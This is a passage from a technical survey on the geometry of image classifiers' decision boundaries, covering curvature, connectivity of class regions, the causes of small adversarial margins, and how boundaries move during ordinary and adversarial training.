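where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The principal directions are the perpendicular directions in which this value is most extreme, and the principal curvatures are the values there. A boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 of them, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10.

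The parabola used earlier, x₁² + 2x₂ − 2 = 0, is a boundary in two dimensions, so it has one principal curvature at each point. At (0.47, 0.89), the boundary point nearest to (1, 2), the curvature is 0.74, so the best-fitting circle has a radius of 1.35. With r = 1.23, the product κr is about 0.9, much too large for the flat-boundary rule to apply.

By one common convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. At the boundary point nearest the image, the curvature cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the distance between them, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer.

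### Connected class regions

A boundary can be flat near each image even when a class's region is split into many disconnected pieces. Some theorems rule out such splits in narrow networks. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) cites one for networks whose layers never widen from input to output. Every class region is connected if the weight matrices have full rank and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any real value. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that disconnected regions require at least one layer wider than the input. Convolutional networks usually have such a layer. For example, a layer with 64 feature maps of 32 by 32 has 65,536 activations, while a 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 input values. Their class regions could therefore be disconnected, and only experiments can show whether they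 are.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between inputs that CaffeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, assigns to the same class. Their algorithm first tries the straight line. If the midpoint has the wrong class, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point with the right class, then repeats this on each half of the path. It checks the resulting path at sampled points.

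They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three types:

- two real images with the same predicted class;
- a real image and an image of something else, adversarially changed to get the same prediction;
- a real image and random noise, changed in the same way.

The algorithm found a nearly straight path for every pair. An adversarial "puma" therefore lies in the same connected region as the real pumas, as far as sampling can show.

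The regions are not convex, though. About 80% of straight lines between two images of a class stayed inside its region, but mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed in the "ship" region, and that indirect paths joined all the remaining pairs.

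A connected region may still have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of a class into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed in the class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional and two transformer-based. In an artificial region with a known hole, the same procedure left loops unfilled only if the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, so it can miss smaller holes. A denser check of two surfaces found another class at six of 8,450 points, so the regions may contain tiny gaps.

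### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) also computed the principal curvatures for LeNet and another convolutional network, NiN, at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero, and the boundary curved substantially in only a few directions.

Different images shared many of these curved directions. From 100 training images, the researchers extracted the 200 directions in which the boundary was most consistently curved. The boundary near new images was also strongly curved along the leading directions, which looked like small, localised stripes. Projecting an adversarial change onto the 200 directions kept 64% of its length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for a random direction. Projecting the difference between two real images kept 10% and 9% respectively, which fits the finding that straight lines between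 images of a class rarely leave that class.

LeNet was also much less robust to noise within these directions than to noise perpendicular to them. Curvature is therefore correlated with vulnerability, and some training methods penalise it. This does not show that curvature causes the vulnerability, since a flat boundary can be just as close to an image. Features of the training data may determine both the curvature and the vulnerability.

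The average curvature also had one sign near natural images and the opposite sign near adversarially changed ones. This is expected, because the changed image lies just across the boundary, so the same bend is measured from the other side. The researchers used the sign to detect small adversarial changes with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, but the method worked less well for larger changes. The paper's text reports a negative average for natural images, while its results table reports a positive one, so the study does not reliably show which way the boundary bends.

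### The nearest boundary in 50 directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) asked how many mutually perpendicular directions from an image lead to a nearby boundary. Their greedy search looks for the shortest change that alters the predicted class, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. Every changed pixel must keep a valid value. The search minimises the length of the change, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss. The reciprocal term pushes the image towards misclassification.

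The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after 50 directions. It covered two convolutional architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when the images move by a given l2 distance along the first or the tenth direction found.

| l2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
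|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 was enough to cross the boundary for most images, even in the tenth direction. The distance kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but slowly and without jumps, and most of the growth came in the first few directions. The changes became visible at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network but were still hard to see at the fiftieth for the ordinary network.

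A single flat boundary would not give this pattern. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that k perpendicular directions can all reach a flat boundary only if the allowed distance is at least √k times the distance to the nearest boundary point. This is because the squares of the cosines between the boundary's normal and the k directions add up to at most 1. If ten directions all crossed a flat boundary within 0.25, its nearest point would be at most 0.25/√10 ≈ 0.08 away. But the ordinary network was still 51% accurate after a change of 0.1 in the first direction. So for many images, either the search missed the nearest point or several pieces of boundary lie on different sides of the image. The 50 directions typically led to more than one class, which makes several pieces plausible.

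Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary between these directions, along 100 random combinations of the 50 for each image. The distances again increased smoothly as they added dimensions, although in a few cases the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them. The averages include only crossings at valid pixel values. For the ordinary network this could exclude up to 60% of the sampled combinations, so the averages may make the boundary look more uniformly close than it is.

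They measured curvature at boundary points near 50 of the images, in ten directions each, with the shape operator. This matrix describes how the boundary's normal turns as one moves along the boundary, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. To calculate it, they expressed one coordinate of the boundary as a function of all the others. Their main findings were:

- The boundary had both positive and negative curvatures at every point. For ordinary networks the average tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image on balance.
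- The boundary was much more curved within the directions found by the search than within random ones.
- Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of real test images.

Adversarial training also moved the boundary farther from the images, as the table shows, and changed which classes lay nearby. With ResNet-50, the nearby classes became more varied for eight of the ten original classes.

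The training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy. The two ordinarily trained networks had almost the same distances. The adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but this difference was much smaller than that between ordinary and adversarial training. Both architectures are residual convolutional networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about multilayer perceptrons. The curvature check on the WideResNet also used only ten images. MNIST networks gave broadly similar results, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, whose pixels are mostly close to the limits of 0 and 1.

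As with any search, these distances are upper bounds. Each direction also restricts later ones, so a better search might change how the distance grows from one direction to the next.

The curvature results have a different limitation, because Paiton and colleagues measured them on networks that use ELU instead of ReLU. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, with zero curvature within each piece and undefined curvature at the creases. ELU is smoother, as it outputs eᵘ − 1 instead of 0 for a negative input u. The substitution hardly changed the accuracies. A ReLU boundary may bend in a similar way over longer distances, since many small flat pieces can approximate a curved surface.

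Paiton and colleagues also criticise earlier curvature formulas, which they tested on spheres of known radius. A formula from Poole and colleagues (2016) had an average error of 1/(nR) for a sphere of radius R in n dimensions. One false zero among n otherwise correct values would produce this error, which hardly matters when n is 3,072. The error could be larger with the formula that Fawzi and colleagues printed in 2017, which leaves out a normalisation of the gradient and so is reliable only if the gradient has length 1.

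### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to nearly every image, and compared these pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly, except that it gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet it makes mistakes arbitrarily close to every number. The paper objects that no one has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) points out that adversarial images in thin pockets would be less worrying than ones that fill large regions.

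In a related picture, narrow spikes of other classes reach towards the image. Paiton and colleagues attribute this idea to Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), who proposed a detection method in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. Yu and colleagues illustrated the shape with a two-dimensional sketch, but their argument relies on the weaker claim that a natural image is close to the boundary even though very few directions reach it within a short distance. They called this almost paradoxical.

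A flat boundary, with no pockets or spikes, can be close to an image in one direction and far away in almost every random direction. A direction reaches the boundary within twice the shortest distance only if it is within 60° of the normal. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁹⁰ is that close to the normal, even though the other class fills the whole space beyond the boundary. So if random noise fails to produce adversarial examples, that is not evidence that they are isolated.

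Direct searches also suggest that adversarial examples are not isolated. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions for a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and 15 for a convolutional network, with l2 changes of up to 5. Random combinations of these directions also fooled the networks, in 99% and 80% of cases respectively. Paiton and colleagues showed that these counts are unreliable, because limiting the pixels to valid values after the search had changed the angles between the directions. Their own search kept the directions perpendicular and still found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. The distances they measured to the boundary grew smoothly from one direction to the next. A narrow spike would instead give one short distance followed by a jump, and scattered pockets would make the distances vary erratically between directions.

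However, fifty directions are less than 2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and sampling can miss very small regions. The evidence shows that typical adversarial examples belong to large regions of another class, but very small regions could still exist elsewhere.

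## Why does the boundary pass so close to images?

A change with an l2 norm of 0.25 is enough to move most CIFAR-10 images across an ordinary network's decision boundary. The classes seem far enough apart to allow much larger input margins. Researchers have instead attributed the small margins to the number of pixels, directions in which images hardly vary, and faint patterns that help networks classify images.

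### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of the ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

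| Dataset | Smallest distance, training image to training image | Smallest distance, test image to training image | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The smallest distance between training images of different classes is 3 to 36 times the usual attack size, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

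Yang and colleagues proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest image. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still labels it a cat. For CIFAR-10, 2r is 0.212, which would give every image an l-infinity input margin of at least 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

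The proof does not show that training can find such a classifier. It assumes access to every possible image of each class, while a real classifier has only the training set. A test image may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class and further from every training image of its own class, in which case the nearest-image rule misclassifies it. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, so closer pairs may exist outside them.

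In practice, the difficulty lies largely in generalising robustness to new images. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of 0.031. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to about 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images. These figures come from a ten-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

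Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, narrowed this gap from 43 to 26 percentage points for a related method called TRADES. Most of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

### The number of pixels

Some theorems show that if the data fill a high-dimensional space evenly enough, any boundary between large classes passes close to most points. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, object that images do not fill their space evenly, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises. They attribute the effect of dimension to the networks rather than to the data.

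Their argument starts with a single unit connected to d pixels. Networks usually begin training with random weights whose variance is 1/d, which keeps activations at a similar size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε will raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. All d contributions add up, so the output changes by about

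ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

For an ordinary image, positive and negative contributions to the output largely cancel, so the output's size barely depends on d, the number of input values. The l-infinity input margin therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its margin would be one-seventh as large. The l2 margin would stay the same, because the l2 norm of the weights is about 1 for any d, but it would shrink relative to the l2 norm of the image.

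Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth occurs in most common deep networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

However, more pixels do not always make a classifier easier to fool. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) enlarged MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, nearly the same change per pixel.

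The two results are compatible because the trained weights resembled the difference between an average three and an average seven. The pixels' contributions to the score therefore added up instead of cancelling, so the score grew with the number of pixels as fast as the attacker's influence did. The √d argument applies only to the extent that trained weights still behave like random ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that dimension does matter.

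Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, counted the dimensions of a class's region instead of those of the image. They started from random noise and changed it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of many such images,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the network's classes, but only about 10 for real images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions must come close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

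High dimension alone cannot explain the tiny margins, though. The space on one side of a flat boundary also has full dimension, however far the boundary is from the data. Salvatore and colleagues also modelled class regions as ellipsoids. When they raised the dimension to its maximum, the l2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 22 to 7 (from about 500 to 50 when squared). But real networks have boundaries within 0.25 of most images.

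### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can lean towards the data in directions in which the data vary little. In images of two pixels, for example, the first pixel, x₁, might be 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The second, x₂, might be random in both classes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01.

The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and gives the point (1, 0) an l2 input margin of 1. Now tilt the boundary to

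x₁ + 20x₂ = 0.

A positive point is on the wrong side only if x₂ is below −0.05, five standard deviations from the mean. If x₂ is normally distributed, this happens less than once in a million times. But the point (1, 0) is now 1/√(1 + 400) ≈ 0.05 from the boundary, 20 times closer than before. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.0025, −0.0499), almost entirely in x₂, the pixel that carries no information about the class.

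This tilt would hardly affect accuracy on new data. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Increasing the angle between the boundary's normal and the first direction from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points.

This shows that a boundary can tilt with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a tilt. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting, in which the boundary tilts to fit a few difficult training images. In their experiments with linear support vector machines, strong regularisation moved the boundary towards the one halfway between the class means, and weak regularisation allowed strong tilts. They distinguish these harmful tilts from ones that improve accuracy. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*,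 conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks.

### The dimpled manifold

In the example, the tilted line passes 0.05 below the positive class and 0.05 above the negative. If clusters of the two classes alternated along x₁, no straight line could do this, and the boundary would have to run alongside the data, dipping under each positive cluster and rising over each negative one.

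Natural images lie on or near the image manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training a deep network first pulls its decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. In this account, shallow dents are enough because the logits change steeply perpendicular to the surface. An adversarial change crosses the nearest dent and leaves the surface, which would explain why it looks like noise rather than the other class.

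Shamir and colleagues observed this directly in a two-layer network trained on points in a plane within three-dimensional space. For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then compared ordinary PGD attacks with attacks restricted to directions along the manifold. The table shows how many times longer the restricted changes had to be in the l2 norm, alongside the factor √(n/k) expected for a flat boundary and k random directions out of n.

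| Dataset | Dimensions of the manifold | Along the manifold | In as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks that avoided the manifold needed changes at most 3% longer than unrestricted ones. This supports the model less strongly than it seems to, because the manifold has few dimensions and almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Only on CIFAR-10 was the boundary further away along the manifold than it would be in random directions. CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset where the unrestricted adversarial changes, judged by their angles, avoided the manifold more than random vectors do.

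*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for attacks along an approximate manifold than for attacks off it. No one knows the true manifold, so the result may depend on the approximation.

### Predictive but fragile features

The two-pixel example changes if the second pixel carries some information. Suppose x₂ averages 0.02 in the positive class and −0.02 in the negative class, still with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of x₂ alone then identifies the class about 98% of the time, yet lowering x₂ by 0.04 turns a typical positive value into a typical negative one. A classifier whose boundary is tilted to make use of x₂ is in this case relying on real evidence.

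In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards useful features equally, whether or not they are robust.

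To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and gave every training image a small adversarial change, with an l2 length of at most 0.5, towards a different class. They relabelled each image with that target class and trained a new network on the result. In one version of this dataset, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every label looked wrong to a person. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the unchanged test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet the figure was 64.4%. With random target classes, the accuracies were 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet.

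The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. Gabriel Goh found that visible features explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets. These features cannot explain the result with fixed targets, because in that case they indicate the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy against l2 changes of 0.5. On the original images, robust accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 70.9% with adversarial training. A similar dataset built with an ordinary network gave no robustness. The choice of training images can therefore make a boundary more robust without changing the training method, though much less so than adversarial training does.

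These results are evidence against overfitting as the main cause of small margins, since overfitted patterns would not help with new images. Overfitting could still explain some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment geometrically. Cat images are moved just across the boundary by adversarial changes and given the other class's label, and the other class's images are treated the same way. A new boundary that fits these shifted images passes close to the old one, so it also works for the original images. They consider this compatible with fragile features, which would correspond to directions off the manifold.

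### Changing the images to move the boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether boundaries lie closer to images along features that help to classify them than along other features. They first trained a multilayer perceptron on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which distinguished the classes. The median l2 input margin was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 in the 99 directions perpendicular to it.

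For real images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. They measured l2 margins within narrow frequency bands, using a version of DeepFool that could add only patterns from one band. Convolutional networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the margins were similar in all bands.

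They then altered the images and trained networks on the results:

- They swapped the low and high frequencies in every image. On MNIST and ImageNet the pattern of margins reversed, so the architecture alone could not have caused it. CIFAR-10 showed no clear change, as its margins had been similar across the bands.
- They removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. The margins at those frequencies became large, and in the highest band they exceeded 5 for 95% of the test images. Accuracy on the original test images fell only from 93.0% to 89.7%.
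- They removed the low frequencies from MNIST. The margins at low frequencies grew, and the network learned to use fine detail that ordinary MNIST networks ignore. It classified 98.7% of the filtered test images correctly.

The boundary also changed when the training images changed. One network first learned from two filtered copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and the other with only high frequencies. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency copy alone, its boundaries at high frequencies had disappeared, and its accuracy on high-frequency images had dropped from 57% to 10%. Training on both copies again restored the boundaries and the accuracy.

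Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold do not easily explain the results on filtered CIFAR-10 images. These images contain no high frequencies, so the boundary could tilt or stay close to them in those directions without changing any prediction on them, but it was far away. This may be because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Training therefore does not build up weights on patterns that never occur, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the initial weights on them. In Shamir and colleagues' artificial data, the spare coordinate was always 0.5 instead of 0, so training could build up weights on it.

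The accounts also differ on adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dents but leave the boundary otherwise similar, while Ilyas and colleagues expect the network to stop relying on fragile features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. Yet on CIFAR-10, the changes made to the images during this training had almost no high-frequency content. This pattern fits a network that has dropped some features better than one whose boundary has only moved back along the directions of attack.

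Useful features do not fully explain why training produces small margins when larger ones are available. In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave multilayer perceptrons two features that each separated the classes perfectly. Along one, the classes alternated 10 units apart, so a boundary with many pieces could have a margin of 5. Along the other, a single flat boundary could separate the classes, but with only a small fraction of that margin. When the size of this second feature was below 0.2, the networks barely used it. Above 0.5, they abruptly switched to using it alone, which made the boundary simpler but lost most of the available margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favors boundaries that leave images of the same class connected by straight paths.

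## Does the boundary move towards or away from images during training?

In ordinary training, the decision boundary first jumps away from the images and then moves back towards them for dozens of epochs (passes through the training data). Some networks that train for much longer become harder to fool again. Most of the evidence for this late recovery comes from attacks of a fixed size rather than measured distances, so it is unclear whether the boundary moves away from the images again.

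### The first 40 epochs

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to measure l2 and l-infinity input margins after every epoch, on 1,000 randomly chosen images from the training and test sets. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until the predicted class changed. Their main results come from a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, and a multilayer perceptron for MNIST.

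Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. This is likely with random weights, because a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image. For a linear classifier with random weights and no bias, the boundary is typically at an l2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d from an image x with d pixels. With 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the image's norm.

The average margins jumped during the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, never returning to their first peak. On Fashion-MNIST, they fell even while the test error was still improving. The MNIST perceptron soon made almost no errors, but its margins continued to shrink slightly. Both norms gave the same pattern, and the boundary was no closer to test images than to training images.

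Adversarial training largely stopped the margins from shrinking. Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of the images in every training batch with adversarial examples from PGD. The margins again jumped during the first epoch. On Fashion-MNIST they then declined only slightly, while on MNIST the average l-infinity margin rose steadily. The average l2 margin on MNIST was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. This was a side effect, because PGD limited the changes to the images by their l-infinity norm.

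This protection can weaken if adversarial training continues for too long. In an experiment in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020), robust accuracy on test images began to drop after the 30th epoch, although the training loss was still falling. The paper attributes the drop to the attack used in training, which became increasingly less effective than a stronger attack. Robust accuracy depends only on how many images are close enough to the boundary for the attack to succeed, so it can drop even if the average margin doesn't.

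DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so a fall in the measured margins shows a fall in the true ones only if DeepFool's error stays about the same. Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool as working on softmax probabilities. A first-order step on these probabilities overestimates the distance more as the network becomes more confident. This possible error would have made the margins appear to grow, so it would not explain the measured fall.

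The narrow range of experiments is a bigger limitation. Mickisch and colleagues say they saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 but left those results and the details of their architectures to a later version of the paper. The published curves cover only simple tasks on which small networks do well.

### Possible reasons for the fall

Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains why the boundary moved closer to the training images, because the margins shrank while the test error was falling, and overfitting should raise the test error. Training and test images also had similar margins, which is further evidence against overfitting.

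Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a network's test loss can get worse while its test error improves. In convolutional networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the test error fell throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss on the test images rose from about the 40th epoch. Vulnerability to small attacks followed the test loss, so stopping training early made the networks more robust. The gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels shrank on training images but grew on test images. A network whose test error is falling may therefore still be overfitting in a way that reduces its robustness.

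Another possible cause is that the networks lack the capacity to represent a boundary that is both accurate and far from the images, so training has to reduce the margin to gain accuracy. Mickisch and colleagues reject this because the same architectures had larger margins after adversarial training. Their argument is strongest for MNIST, where the adversarially trained perceptron also made almost no errors. For CIFAR-10, the argument has some support from Paiton and colleagues, who found that the training method affects boundary distances far more than the architecture does, although they measured only networks that had finished training.

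Misclassified images may explain part of the fall. They were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and this distance shrank further during both ordinary and adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss, which penalises errors heavily, pulls the boundary towards these images. Once the boundary passes an image, the network classifies it correctly but with a very small margin, which lowers the average for correctly classified images. However, the margins of correctly classified images fell by more than these newly correct images could account for.

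This argument also has a gap. DeepFool searches for any change of class, so the boundary nearest a misclassified image may lead to another wrong class. A small distance therefore does not show that the network is close to correcting the error.

Mickisch and colleagues do not fully explain their results, but the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described could account for them. If a network learned broad patterns first and faint but predictive ones later, its test error would fall while small changes to an image became more likely to change the network's prediction. Mickisch and colleagues did not test this.

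### The boundary's speed relative to one image

The average margin can stay the same while the boundary moves away from some images and towards others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the boundary's speed relative to a single correctly classified image.

Let φ(x, θ) be the output margin of an input x when the network has the weights θ. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image x, and let R be the distance between them, which is the image's l2 input margin. As training changes the weights, x̂ moves, but it always stays on the boundary, so φ(x̂, θ) = 0 at all times. Differentiating this condition with respect to time gives

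∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇_θφ · θ′ = 0,

where x̂′ and θ′ are the rates at which the point and the weights change. The two gradients, with respect to the pixels and the weights, are those at x̂.

The shortest line from the image to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The gradient ∇ₓφ at x̂ therefore points straight at the image, where φ is positive. The distance R grows as fast as x̂ moves in the opposite direction:

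R′ = −∇ₓφ · x̂′ / ‖∇ₓφ‖.

The differentiated condition lets us replace −∇ₓφ · x̂′ with ∇_θφ · θ′, so the speed is

R′ = ∇_θφ · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ‖.

The numerator is the rate at which the weight update raises the output margin at the old boundary point. If it is positive, that point now belongs to the image's class, so the boundary has moved further away. Dividing by the slope converts the change in output margin into a distance. For l-infinity margins, only the denominator changes, to use the l1 norm.

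The linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 provides a check. The point (4, 2) has an l2 margin of 2, and its nearest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4). Suppose that training raises the first weight at a rate of 1 and leaves the other weight and the bias alone. The numerator is then the first coordinate of the boundary point, 2.8, and the denominator is 5, so the speed is 0.56. We can also calculate it from the distance formula for linear classifiers,

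R = (4w₁ + 2w₂ + b) / √(w₁² + w₂²),

whose derivative with respect to w₁ is 4/5 − (10 × 3)/125 = 0.56.

The formula also gives the right answer when training only scales up the weights and bias. If w₁, w₂ and b grow at the rates 3, 4 and −10, the numerator is 3 × 2.8 + 4 × 0.4 − 10 = 0, so the boundary does not move, although the output margin of (4, 2) increases at a rate of 10.

One update can move the boundary away from some images and towards others, because it tilts the boundary. In the same example, the point (−0.8, 5.6) is also in the positive class with a margin of 2, and its nearest boundary point is (−2, 4). Raising the first weight at a rate of 1 moves the boundary towards (−0.8, 5.6) at a speed of 2/5 = 0.4.

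Xu and colleagues assume that the output margin is differentiable at x̂ and that x̂ moves smoothly. In a deep network, however, another part of the boundary may become the nearest, so that x̂ jumps to a distant point. Parts of the boundary can also disappear. The formula still works for a point that is only locally the nearest, but then it gives the speed of that part of the boundary.

### Opposite movements under adversarial training

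Xu and colleagues applied the formula to ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They started from two partly trained versions:

- An ordinarily trained network with 85% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.
- An adversarially trained network with 75% accuracy and 42% robust accuracy.

They trained each network adversarially for one step on a batch of images, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. For the correctly classified images in the batch, they used 100 iterations of FAB to find the nearest boundary points and discarded any that failed a check for being locally nearest. About 85% passed.

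Adversarial training moved the boundary away from about 70% of the vulnerable images, those with margins below 8/255. It moved the boundary towards the rest (28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second), even though these images were used to calculate the update.

This is consistent with the stable average margins that Mickisch and colleagues found, since gains and losses can offset each other. The measurement covers a single step in each network, so it doesn't show whether the same images keep losing margin or regain it in later steps. Xu and colleagues treated these opposite movements as a problem and designed a training method, DyART, to reduce them.

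### Robustness that appears late in training

Training a network for much longer can make it robust, even without training on adversarial examples. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked the test images with PGD as training went on, using l-infinity changes of 0.03 to 0.20. Robust accuracy often began to rise long after test accuracy had levelled off. They call this delayed robustness, after "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

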